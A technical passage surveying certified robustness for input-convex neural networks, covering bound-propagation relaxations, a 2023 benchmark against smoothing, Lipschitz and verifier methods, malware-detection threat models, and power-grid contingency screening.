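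No slope is best for every input. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that when a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a tightest linear lower bound, because changing the slope raises the line on one side of zero and lowers it on the other. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the slopes as free parameters and improve them by gradient steps on a GPU. Any slopes from 0 to 1 give a valid bound, so stopping the optimization early may leave the bound looser but still valid.

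For the running example at (1, 3), keep the slope of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at 1 and let t be the slope of ReLU(x1). The bound is

(1 + t)x1 + x2 − 2,

with value 2 + t at (1, 3) and gradient (1 + t, 1). The ℓ1 radius is (2 + t)/(1 + t). The tangent has t = 1 and gives 1.5, while t = 0 gives 2, the exact radius. In ℓ∞ the radius is (2 + t)/(2 + t) = 1 for every t, so there is nothing to gain.

The tangent is one of the candidates, so the best slopes give a certificate at least as good as the tangent's. Each multiplier in the dual solution for the exact radius is a slope times the weight that reaches the neuron from later layers. The best slopes therefore give the exact radius for any input-convex ReLU network with a nonempty unprotected region.

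For ordinary networks, Xu and colleagues note that the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program built from the same neuron bounds, which may still be looser than the true bound. To close the gap, their verifier splits the problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off. An input-convex network doesn't need this splitting for its protected class.

### The limits of treating neurons separately

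The tightest way to relax a ReLU on its own is the triangle relaxation, which allows any output that is at least 0, at least v, and at most the upper line from step 2. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this relaxation limits how tight the bounds from a large family of methods, including CROWN, can be. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds the relaxation allows for ordinary ReLU networks. The certified radii improved only slightly, and the smallest changes found by an attack were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than those radii.

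Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked whether a better choice of network could avoid the problem. They call an analysis precise if it finds the true minimum and maximum of the network's output on every box of inputs. Their main negative result is that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) has a precise triangle analysis.

This seems to be a problem for convex classifiers, since max(x, y) is convex, but only the upper bound is loose in the example below. An input-convex network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the ReLU is at most (x − y + 1)/2 and the output is at most (x + y + 1)/2. This upper bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), where the true maximum is 1. With slope 0, the lower bound is y. Its minimum on the square is 0, the same as the true minimum.

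The same happens in every input-convex ReLU network. The lower part of the triangle is the ReLU itself, and the linear program in the previous section uses only this part, so the minimum it finds is exact. All the error is in the upper bound, which matters only for the unprotected class. For example, the score max(x, y) − 1.2 is −0.7 at (0.5, 0.5) and at most −0.2 on the unit square, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is valid. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.3, so it fails to certify this radius.

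The theorem shows that at least one convex, nondecreasing, piecewise linear function of two inputs has no network with a precise analysis. Other functions in this class do have one. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) has a precise analysis because each upper line is exact at the ends of its range. Baader and colleagues proved that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network with a precise analysis.

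The result also covers only relaxations that use a neuron's single weighted input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relaxes the neuron jointly with all its inputs. On the unit square, ReLU(x − y) is at most x and at most 1 − y. Adding y to the second bound gives an upper bound of exactly 1 for the maximum, so the error disappears.

Relaxing whole layers at once still doesn't guarantee exact bounds for general networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even the best convex relaxation of each layer can give bounds that are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, the hidden values (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both possible, so a convex relaxation must also allow their midpoint (1, 1), which no input produces. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from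 these values, which is 0 at the midpoint, although the true minimum is 1.

The example depends on negative weights between hidden layers. In an input-convex network, each hidden value is convex, so its average over two inputs is at least as large as its value at the averaged input. The score never decreases when a hidden value increases, so these averages never make the lower bound too low, even when no input produces them.

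Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, tighten the relaxations used for ordinary networks by adding constraints on selected products of pairs of neurons. This gives tighter bounds than linear programming and is faster than semidefinite programming, which tracks all such products. They also save time by trying fast verifiers first and using slower ones only where those fail. For a convex classifier, such methods are most useful on the unprotected class, where a defender needs upper bounds.

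## Measured radii, accuracy and running time against other methods

In the main experiments, Pfrommer and colleagues (2023) compared how many inputs convex networks and seven other methods protect on four two-class tasks. The convex networks did best in ℓ1. In ℓ2 they were generally slightly behind Gaussian smoothing, and in ℓ∞ they were well behind the leading rival on two of the tasks. They certified an input in 2 to 3 milliseconds, while smoothing and bound propagation took seconds or minutes.

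### Certified accuracy at every threshold

Certified accuracy depends on the threshold τ as well as the radius. For a convex score, one gradient per test input is enough to compute it for every combination of the two, because adding τ to the score leaves the gradient s unchanged. If g is the score without τ, the certified radius is

r(x, τ) = (g(x) + τ) / ‖s‖∗

divided as usual by the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, if there is one.

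Suppose a test set has four protected inputs with scores 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, whose gradients have dual norms 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, respectively. It also has four unprotected inputs with scores −3, −2, −0.5 and 0.5.

| τ | Clean accuracy, protected | Clean accuracy, unprotected | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
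| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Every row uses the same network. Raising τ from 0 to 1 doubles the certified accuracy at radius 1, but the classifier then flags half of the unprotected inputs.

Pfrommer and colleagues compared methods at the threshold where the two clean accuracies are equal, which is τ = 0 in this example. For networks whose output they could shift directly, they read this threshold off the receiver operating characteristic. For smoothing, shifting the underlying network's threshold affects the majority vote only indirectly, so they used a binary search, reclassifying the test set at each step until the two accuracies differed by less than 1%.

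They considered the full surface of certified accuracy to require too much computation for most rivals. That is true of a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which generally needs a new run for each pair of radius and threshold. The other rivals need less computation, and comparing whole surfaces is feasible for several of them. A Lipschitz network's denominator does not depend on τ either, so the same shortcut works. With smoothing, a tester could save the underlying network's score for every noisy copy and recount the votes at each threshold.

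A single curve covers only one threshold, and a working filter would use others. If one file in 1,000 is malware and a detector is 95% accurate on both classes, then out of 100,000 files it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones but also flags 4,995 clean ones. Its operator would lower τ to flag fewer clean files, and the methods might then rank differently. Lowering τ by t reduces a convex radius by t/‖s‖∗, so inputs with small gradients lose the most. In the example, lowering τ from 0 to −1 reduces the first protected input's radius by 1 and the second's by 2. A Lipschitz network's radii all shrink by the same amount, so two methods with identical curves at the balanced threshold can differ at a lower one.

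### The tasks and the rival methods

The four tasks were telling 3 from 8 in MNIST, shirts from T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and one malware family from the others in Malimg. As in the cascade test, the Allaple.A family stood in for clean software, here with 2,949 files. The protected class was a random sample of the same size from the other 24 families. The convex network for cats and dogs used the absolute-value feature map.

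Pfrommer and colleagues evaluated the methods on the first 1,000 test examples of each task, about 500 of them from the protected class. With that many examples, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

| Method | How it certifies | Network in the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing with Gaussian, Laplacian or uniform noise | takes a majority vote over thousands of noisy copies, with a larger radius for a larger majority | 18-layer ResNet, or 40-layer Wide ResNet for cats and dogs |
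| Splitting noise | averages over a fixed set of noise patterns, which removes the element of chance, and certifies ℓ1 | same as for smoothing |
| Cayley layers | use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve ℓ2 distances | 200 and 50 hidden units for MNIST, otherwise a 9-layer ResNet |
| ℓ∞-distance nets | use neurons that output the ℓ∞ distance from their input to a stored point, which cannot magnify ℓ∞ distances | 5 or 6 layers, with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer |
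| α,β-CROWN | tunes the slopes in bound propagation and splits unresolved cases by whether a neuron is on or off | one hidden layer of 200 units |

Cayley layers and ℓ∞-distance nets took too long to run on Malimg's 512×512 images, so the researchers left them out of that task.

### Results in each norm

In the ℓ1 norm, the convex networks' certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks, and only α,β-CROWN had radii close to theirs. The largest gap was on Malimg, where the convex networks' radii were two orders of magnitude larger than those of the smoothing methods.

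Part of that lead comes from a limit on the radius that smoothing can certify. Brau and colleagues explain that, for Gaussian noise and two classes, the radius is σΨ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. The certifier has to estimate p from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the sample establishes only that p is at least 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. The largest radius that smoothing can certify with that sample size and confidence is therefore 3.81σ.

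| Task | σ for Gaussian smoothing | Largest possible ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 cats and dogs | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Malimg | 14 | 53 |

A change's ℓ2 size never exceeds its ℓ1 size, so an ℓ2 radius of 53 also certifies ℓ1 changes up to 53. Malimg pixel values range from 0 to 1, so this covers changing 53 of an image's 262,144 pixels from black to white. The closed-form radius of a convex network has no comparable upper limit.

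More noise would increase the largest radius that smoothing can certify, but might lower its accuracy. For Malimg, Pfrommer and colleagues tried noise levels of 3.5, 7, 10.5 and 14 and chose the highest, so the best level may be above 14. For splitting noise, they stopped at 100 because certifying a file already took several minutes. The convex network's lead on Malimg is large, but these experiments do not show how much of it would remain if smoothing used more noise.

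In ℓ2, the convex radii were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing, but the smoothing guarantee is probabilistic. Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The smoothed classifier's predictions are also random, while a convex network gives the same answer every time. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that if someone classifies an altered input often enough, the smoothed classifier will eventually misclassify it, even when the change is within the certified radius.

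In the ℓ∞ norm, the convex networks were comparable to smoothing and α,β-CROWN on every task, but ℓ∞-distance nets had much larger radii on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with slightly lower clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The ℓ∞-distance nets failed on cats and dogs, where their accuracy stayed near 50% throughout training, so the researchers omitted them from that comparison. They did learn to separate planes from cars, an easier CIFAR-10 task where a large feature such as blue sky is enough to distinguish the classes.

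The convex network is therefore a strong candidate against an attacker who makes large changes to a few features. An ℓ∞-distance net is the better choice against small changes to all features, if it can learn the task.

### Running time

Pfrommer and colleagues measured the average time per input on a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. The table gives seconds.

| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
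|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Laplacian smoothing | 2.23 | 114.8 | 2.51 | 5.81 |
| Uniform smoothing | 2.18 | 112.4 | 2.44 | 5.80 |
| Splitting noise | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | not run | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 0.14 | not run | 0.12 | not run |

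At these speeds, one card could certify about 29 million Malimg files a day with the convex network, 770 files with Gaussian smoothing and 87 files with splitting noise. The difference matters most for a filter that has to certify everything it flags. Someone auditing a few hundred inputs before deployment could use any of these methods, except perhaps splitting noise on large files.

The running times for α,β-CROWN cover only a yes-or-no check at one radius. Finding the largest radius it can certify takes several runs, so these times understate how much slower it is than the convex network, which needs one gradient to compute its radii in all three norms.

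The Cayley network was three times as fast as the convex network on MNIST, where both had hidden layers of 200 and 50 units. It was about 25 times slower on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it was a 9-layer ResNet. Brau and colleagues note that deployed software can compute the orthogonal matrices once and store them, which may reduce the running time if the 2023 code recomputed them for each input. Convex networks are therefore faster than smoothing and verification, but not always faster than Lipschitz networks.

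### How fair the comparison was

The result for α,β-CROWN reflects the network it certified as much as the verifier itself. The verifier's running time can grow exponentially with network size, so Pfrommer and colleagues gave it a network with one hidden layer of 200 units and limited case splitting to 30 seconds. They trained this network to resist ℓ∞ attacks, with a maximum change of 2/255 for the cats and dogs, 0.3 for the handwritten digits and 0.1 for the other two tasks. They then used it for all three norms, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 results come from a network trained only for ℓ∞ attacks.

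A verifier can also run on the convex network. Tuned slopes can give the exact radius there, so α,β-CROWN should be able to certify at least as much as the closed-form formula, given enough time. Running both on the same network would show how much certified radius is lost by using the faster formula. The 2023 experiments changed the network and the certifier together, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

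Several rivals certify only one norm, and the researchers converted their radii to the others. The conversion can be severe in one direction.

| Task | Divisor from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ | Divisor from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 28 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 3,072 |
| Malimg | 512 | 262,144 |

In the other direction, from ℓ2 to ℓ1, the radius stays the same, which can also understate a method's robustness. The earlier score that averages 100 features had an ℓ2 radius of 10 and an ℓ1 radius of 100, but a certifier that used only the ℓ2 radius would report 10 for both. These conversions are valid, and a defender without a better bound would have to use them, but comparing the convex network with methods designed for each norm is more informative. Its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results look weaker by that standard, since Gaussian smoothing is slightly ahead in ℓ2 and ℓ∞-distance nets are far ahead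 in ℓ∞ on two tasks.

The other methods were also not trained to favour the protected class. They certify both classes, whereas a convex network protects one by design. Training a Lipschitz network to favour one class would be a small change. Its training loss usually penalises margins below a chosen size on every example, and the developer could instead require a large margin on protected examples and only a correct label on the rest. This might give larger radii for the protected class at the same clean accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues did not test this variant, so their results do not show how much of the convex network's performance comes from convexity and how much from concentrating on one class.

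Other choices favoured the competing methods. For cats and dogs, smoothing used a 40-layer network trained for 1,200 passes through the data, while the convex network had about 21,000 convolution weights and trained for 150 passes. To save time, the researchers ran smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies and calculated the radii as if they had used 100,000 with the same vote proportions. For a unanimous vote, this raises the Gaussian radius by 19%, from 3.20σ to 3.81σ. If the running times come from the same shortened runs, a full certificate would take about ten times as long as the time listed in the table.

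The tasks limit what we can conclude from the results. All four have only two classes, and every method had high clean accuracy on MNIST and Malimg. Cats and dogs is the hardest of the four but is still far simpler than the ten-class and thousand-class problems that researchers now use to compare certified networks.

### How the rivals have improved

Lipschitz networks have improved considerably since 2023. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results for a new design and several older ones, including the Cayley layers from the 2023 comparison. The table shows accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with ℓ2 radii on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

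| Network | Generated training images | Clean | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 21 million parameters | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Cayley, 68 million parameters | yes | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

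At the largest radius, the newer Cayley network certifies 22 percentage points more of the test set than the original, and LipNeXt adds only another 1.5 points. Most of the gain at that radius therefore came from better training, a larger network and extra images generated by a diffusion model, not from a new kind of layer. The Cayley baseline that Pfrommer and colleagues used thus understates what the same layers can do now.

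LipNeXt's main contribution is scale. Its optimiser keeps each weight matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at every training step. Because the rotation is small, the first few terms of a series approximate it well. An exact correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error. The network also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all ℓ2 distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

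With these changes, they trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One model reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Another, trained for larger perturbations, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save computation, so the reliability of its Lipschitz constant depends on that arithmetic.

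Verifiers have advanced too. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2021, 2022 and 2025. One recent addition is *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). When a verifier splits a problem into cases, each case implies linear constraints on the input. *Clip-and-Verify* uses these constraints to remove the parts of the input region that the case rules out, which tightens the bounds on neurons throughout the network. In some tests this reduced the number of cases by 96%. The method runs on a graphics processor. In one comparison it took 0.0028 seconds per round and a standard linear-programming solver took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

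α,β-CROWN also came first among 13 tools in the 2026 competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent. The report also gives current ℓ∞ results for seven-layer image networks whose training aimed at certification. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per test image.

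| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The networks for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, are much larger than the 200-unit network in the 2023 comparison, but verifying them is still slow. Across six such networks, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 test questions undecided after spending at least 34 days of computing time on those 2,994. A convex network avoids this computation entirely for its protected class.

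Maleki and colleagues report that their second-order cone relaxations are competitive with α,β-CROWN on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* reports relative improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy over the best earlier smoothing method. The gains are concentrated at large radii. At small radii, the new method was about equal to the older ones, and in some cases slightly worse.

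These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 results, because the newer tests involve many classes and count certificates for all of them. No later published benchmark appears to compare feature-convex networks with current methods. The 2026 competition had 30 sets of test problems, including one on malware classification with about 4,000 inputs per file, but none based on input-convex networks. One set uses two-level lattice networks, a special design with its own fast verification algorithms, to compare those algorithms with general verifiers. A set of input-convex networks could allow the same comparison for verification methods designed for them.

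The ℓ2 results are probably the most out of date, because better training has improved Cayley networks so much. The speed advantage over smoothing is more likely to last, since a smoothed classifier still has to process thousands of noisy copies of each input. Whether the ℓ1 lead will last is harder to predict, because the recent Lipschitz and verification results above are for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A new ℓ1 comparison would need competing methods trained for that norm and for one protected class.

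## What the guarantee covers in malware detection and power-grid screening

A certified radius helps a defender only if the norm measures something that limits the attacker. That is doubtful in malware detection, where an attacker can rewrite much of a file and the malware will still work. Power-grid screening needs no norm, because the safe inputs fill a known convex region and the operator can prove that the network classifies no input outside that region as safe.

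### What a radius means in bytes

In the Malimg images that Pfrommer and colleagues used, each pixel is one byte of a file, divided by 255 to give a value between 0 and 1. Changing k bytes therefore has an ℓ1 size of at most k, so an ℓ1 radius of r covers arbitrary changes to fewer than r bytes. If the radius is 100, an attacker can overwrite any 99 bytes with any values, or change 1,000 bytes by up to 25 each, and the classifier will still flag the file.

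An ℓ2 radius can also be converted to bytes. Changing k bytes moves the input by at most √k in ℓ2, so a radius of r covers arbitrary changes to fewer than r² bytes. The largest ℓ2 radius that Gaussian smoothing could certify on Malimg, about 53, covers about 2,800 bytes, but converting it to ℓ1 gives a radius of only 53. The convex network's large ℓ1 lead on this dataset therefore probably overstates its lead in bytes.

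A defender who cares about the number of altered bytes can also certify that number directly, using a calculation that is not in the 2023 paper. If a byte has value v and gradient entry s, changing it can lower the tangent by at most s·v when s is positive and |s|(1 − v) when s is negative. If the k largest of these amounts add up to less than the score, no change to k bytes can evade the classifier. Suppose the score is 1 and the four largest amounts are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, all from bytes with value 1. The ℓ1 radius is 1/0.4 = 2.5, which covers changes to any two bytes. The three largest amounts add up to 0.9, so the direct calculation covers changes to any three.

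### Why inserting one byte defeats the count

These counts apply only to overwriting. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one position, which can change all 262,144 pixels of a 512×512 image. The shift has no effect within a run of identical bytes, but neighbouring bytes in compressed or encrypted data are nearly unrelated and differ on average by about a third of the pixel range. If the whole image consists of such data, one inserted byte produces an ℓ1 change of about 88,000.

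The certificate also covers many changes that no attacker would make, since overwriting arbitrary bytes usually breaks a program. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the byte interpretation as primarily illustrative and do not expect it to have immediate practical impact, because a small edit, such as reordering unrelated instructions, can produce a large change in every norm. The radii also do not measure how far malware is from legitimate software, because a malware family is used in place of clean files.

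Edit distance handles insertions better because it counts an inserted byte as one edit wherever it goes. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness to these edits with a form of randomized smoothing. Its classifier takes a vote over many copies of the file, in which each byte has been deleted with probability p.

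If an attacker replaces r bytes, all of them disappear from a shortened copy with probability pʳ. The copy is then the same as one made from the original file, so the malicious share of the vote can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds when the attacker also inserts and deletes bytes. With p = 0.995, 128 edits can lower the share by at most 47 percentage points, so a unanimous malicious vote remains a majority.

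On one collection of Windows programs, this deletion rate gave a median certified radius of 137 bytes and an accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. That median is close to the formula's maximum of 138 bytes when flagging a file requires a majority of votes. Huang and colleagues then favoured the malicious class by lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file, much as a defender raises τ for a convex score. This increased the median radius for the malicious class to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By their formula, a radius that large requires a threshold of about 5% of the votes.

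The method needs about a thousand runs of the network per file, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. On a second collection, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% for a median radius of only 22 bytes. A later method, *AdaptDel* (2025), varies the deletion rate with the input, for example with its length, to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Convex networks appear to have no comparable edit-distance certificate. The tangent bound needs fixed-length inputs, and an insertion can move a file far in that input space.

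### Whether a malware author needs a small change

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz object more fundamentally that any limit on the size of a change, whether it uses a norm or edit distance, is the wrong threat model for malware. A spammer who imitates a bank has to keep the bank's logo recognisable because a person will look at the message. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so a malware author can change the file as much as they like, provided it still does the same thing.

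One proposed alternative is a monotonic classifier that uses only features an attacker can increase but not decrease, such as the number of sections in a file. Its guarantee holds for changes of any size.

This guarantee reduced accuracy considerably. On 40 hand-picked features, boosted decision trees had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 76.2% with the monotone constraint and 92.3% without it. Neural networks had 69.0% with it and 89.9% without it. None of the attacks in the experiment evaded the monotone models, but none evaded the ordinary neural network on the same features either, so much of the practical protection came from the choice of features. The proof also requires the defender to know what attackers can do. For example, removing a statically imported function is difficult only for attackers who don't have the source code.

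The best reply to the objection is that norm limits suit attacks in which each change takes effort. Huang and colleagues point out that many attacks on malware detectors make a series of small, function-preserving edits, so the edit distance grows roughly in proportion to the work involved. A certificate then gives the minimum work needed to evade the detector. Even a modest radius can exceed the number of edits needed to defeat simpler defences, such as YARA rules, the byte patterns that security analysts commonly use to recognise malware. In a sample of files, 83% of the matches from one set of these rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

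This reply is only partly convincing for malware, because edits can take very little effort. When Huang and colleagues let six published attacks make as many edits as they wanted, four went well beyond the distances the method could certify. Attackers still succeeded least often against the smoothed detector in four of the six cases, but that is an experimental result, not a guarantee.

The reply works better for spam, where each altered word can weaken the message. Nelson and colleagues consider ℓ1 distance a natural measure of edits to spam, with larger weights for the parts the spammer most needs to keep, such as the link people are meant to follow. The tangent certificate can use these weights directly. However, Nelson and colleagues also proved that when a decision region is convex, an attacker can efficiently find evasions with a small weighted distance.

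Some certificates measure changes to extracted features instead of bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, represent each Windows program as 2,381 features and take a majority vote over 50 random variants of those features. They report an ℓ2 radius in feature space, using the formula for Gaussian smoothing. That formula's proof assumes Gaussian noise on every feature, but their variants set some groups of features to zero and add noise to only some of the rest, so the formula does not establish the radius they report. Even a valid radius in feature space would not limit the number of bytes an attacker can change, because one edit can alter many features at once.

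In their experiments, smoothing helped only slightly against realistic evasion. After a tool rewrote programs without changing their function, the ordinary classifier detected 99.80% of the malware and the smoothed one detected 99.86%. The gap was large only when the researchers added artificial noise similar to the noise used to train the smoothed classifier.

### Screening a power grid

In a power grid, the one-sided error comes from equipment failures, not an attacker. When a transmission line fails, its power flows through other lines and may overload them, which can start a cascade of failures. Operators therefore check in advance whether the grid would survive particular outages, called contingencies. US rules require it to remain stable after the loss of any single component. Checking every combination of k failures, known as N − k screening, quickly becomes impractical as k grows.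 A grid with 100 lines has 4,950 pairs of lines that could fail. Each failed pair leaves 98 lines, each with a lower and an upper limit on its flow, so there are about 970,000 limits to check.

*Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024) replaces most of this work with a single run of a network. The input x lists the power generated minus the power consumed at each point of the grid. An input is unsafe if it would overload a line in at least one contingency. The unsafe inputs are the protected class because accepting one could lead to a blackout, while flagging a safe input only makes the operator more cautious.

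The researchers know the true safe region because they use DC power flow, a standard linear approximation. In this model, the flow on each line is a weighted sum of the inputs, with different weights for each contingency. Every limit is therefore a linear inequality aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex polyhedron with one flat face for each inequality that is not redundant. An input-convex network suits this problem because the region it accepts, where g(x) ≤ 0, is also convex.

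### One convex problem per face

The classifier never accepts an unsafe input exactly when its accepted region lies inside the polyhedron. To check this, Christianson and colleagues solve one problem for each face:

zⱼ = the maximum of aⱼ·x subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

The value zⱼ is the furthest that the accepted region extends in the direction of face j. If zⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every face, the whole region satisfies every limit. If zⱼ > bⱼ for some face, the region contains an input that breaks limit j, so the test is exact.

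Each problem is convex because it maximises a linear function over a convex set. For a ReLU network, each problem becomes a linear program with the same neuron inequalities as the exact-radius calculation. Proving the reverse, that the network accepts every safe input, would mean maximising the convex score over the polyhedron, which is hard in general. The operator can therefore prove that there are no false negatives, but has to estimate the false-alarm rate from test data.

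For example, suppose the safe region is the square where x₁ and x₂ are both between −2 and 2, and the network's score is |x₁| + |x₂| − 3. The accepted region is a diamond with corners at distance 3 from the origin. The largest value of x₁ in this region is 3, which exceeds the limit of 2, so the test fails. The network accepts the unsafe point (3, 0).

### Rescaling the network during training

Shrinking the accepted region can repair a network that fails the test. Let r be the largest of the ratios zⱼ/bⱼ, and replace the score g(x) with g(rx). If the new classifier accepts x, then the old one accepted rx, so aⱼ·(rx) ≤ zⱼ ≤ r·bⱼ. Dividing by r gives aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ for every face, so x is safe. This only requires multiplying the weights on the input by r, which leaves the hidden weights nonnegative and the score convex.

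In the example, r is 3/2 and the new score is 1.5|x₁| + 1.5|x₂| − 3. The diamond now has corners at distance 2 and fits inside the square.

The method requires the origin to be strictly inside the safe region, so that every bⱼ is positive, and it requires the accepted region to be bounded. Christianson and colleagues centred the data on the average operating point, which makes the first condition reasonable. They bounded the accepted region by making the network flag everything outside a large box around the data.

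Rescaling after training can make the classifier flag much of the safe region. In the example, the diamond has an area of 8 and the square has an area of 16, so the repaired classifier flags half of the safe region. The loss can be much worse with more inputs, because dividing all lengths by r divides the volume by rⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. With 26 inputs, shrinking all lengths by a factor of 1.1 removes about 92% of the accepted volume.

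Christianson and colleagues therefore rescale during training. They first train the network normally for 500 epochs, and then repeat these steps for another 9,500:

1. Solve the problem for every face and find the one with the largest ratio zⱼ/bⱼ, which gives r.
2. Compute the loss of the rescaled score g(rx) on a batch of examples.
3. Update the weights, taking into account that r also depends on them, and set any negative hidden weights to zero.

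The third step uses a differentiable optimisation layer, which computes how the solution of a convex problem changes with the network's weights. Only the face with the largest ratio needs this heavier computation. Training always computes the loss on the rescaled network, so it favours shapes that still fit the data after rescaling. In the example, training could replace the diamond with the score max(|x₁|, |x₂|) − 2, which accepts the whole square.

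### Results on the 39-bus grid

The researchers tested the method on the IEEE 39-bus network, a standard test grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators or consumers connect. They considered failures of up to two lines, generated 14,000 random demand patterns and used 2,000 of them for testing. After they removed redundant limits, 3,613 inequalities in 26 variables defined the safe region. The neural networks had one to three hidden layers of 50 neurons.

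| Classifier | Unsafe inputs accepted | Safe inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Input-convex, rescaled during training | 0% | 2–5% |
| Ordinary neural network | 1–3% | 0.5–1% |

The input-convex networks were 10 to 20 times faster than checking every inequality. The ordinary networks raised fewer false alarms, but they missed some unsafe inputs even when the researchers gave those inputs extra weight in training.

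The network can also help operators choose how much power each generator should produce. Replacing the thousands of safety limits with a one-layer convex network made this calculation nearly 10 times faster. The average cost of generation rose by no more than 0.1%, and the calculation failed to find a solution for about 1% more of the demand patterns. A network with two hidden layers only halved the time, and one with three gave no improvement.

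One training run solves 3,613 convex problems in each of 9,500 epochs, or about 34 million in total. This up-front computation is worthwhile if the operator screens many inputs on the same grid, but a change to the lines or their limits changes the polyhedron, so the operator then has to repeat at least the containment test.

### A guarantee for every input

The containment proof covers every possible input, not just those near an input that the classifier has already flagged. It also shows that the classifier catches every input that is unsafe in the grid model. Certified radii show only that a prediction is stable, so a spam filter with large radii may still miss unaltered spam. Test data alone could not establish that the classifier never misses an unsafe input, since finding no misses in 2,000 trials is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.15%.

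An operator can extend the proof to cover measurement errors. If the error in x can be as large as ε in some norm, the operator lowers each limit bⱼ by ε times the dual norm of aⱼ and repeats the containment test. If the test passes, every accepted input remains safe under any error up to that size. This protects inputs inside the convex region, where the tangent gives no certificate.

The proof depends on how accurately the safe region is described. DC power flow is an approximation, so an input that is safe in the model could still overload a real line. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, notes that fast linear screening carries no statistical guarantee, while checking every credible outage with a full power-flow calculation is too slow for real-time use. Christianson and colleagues left out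 failures that split the grid into separate parts and failures that were unsafe more than 90% of the time, so operators would have to deal with these separately.
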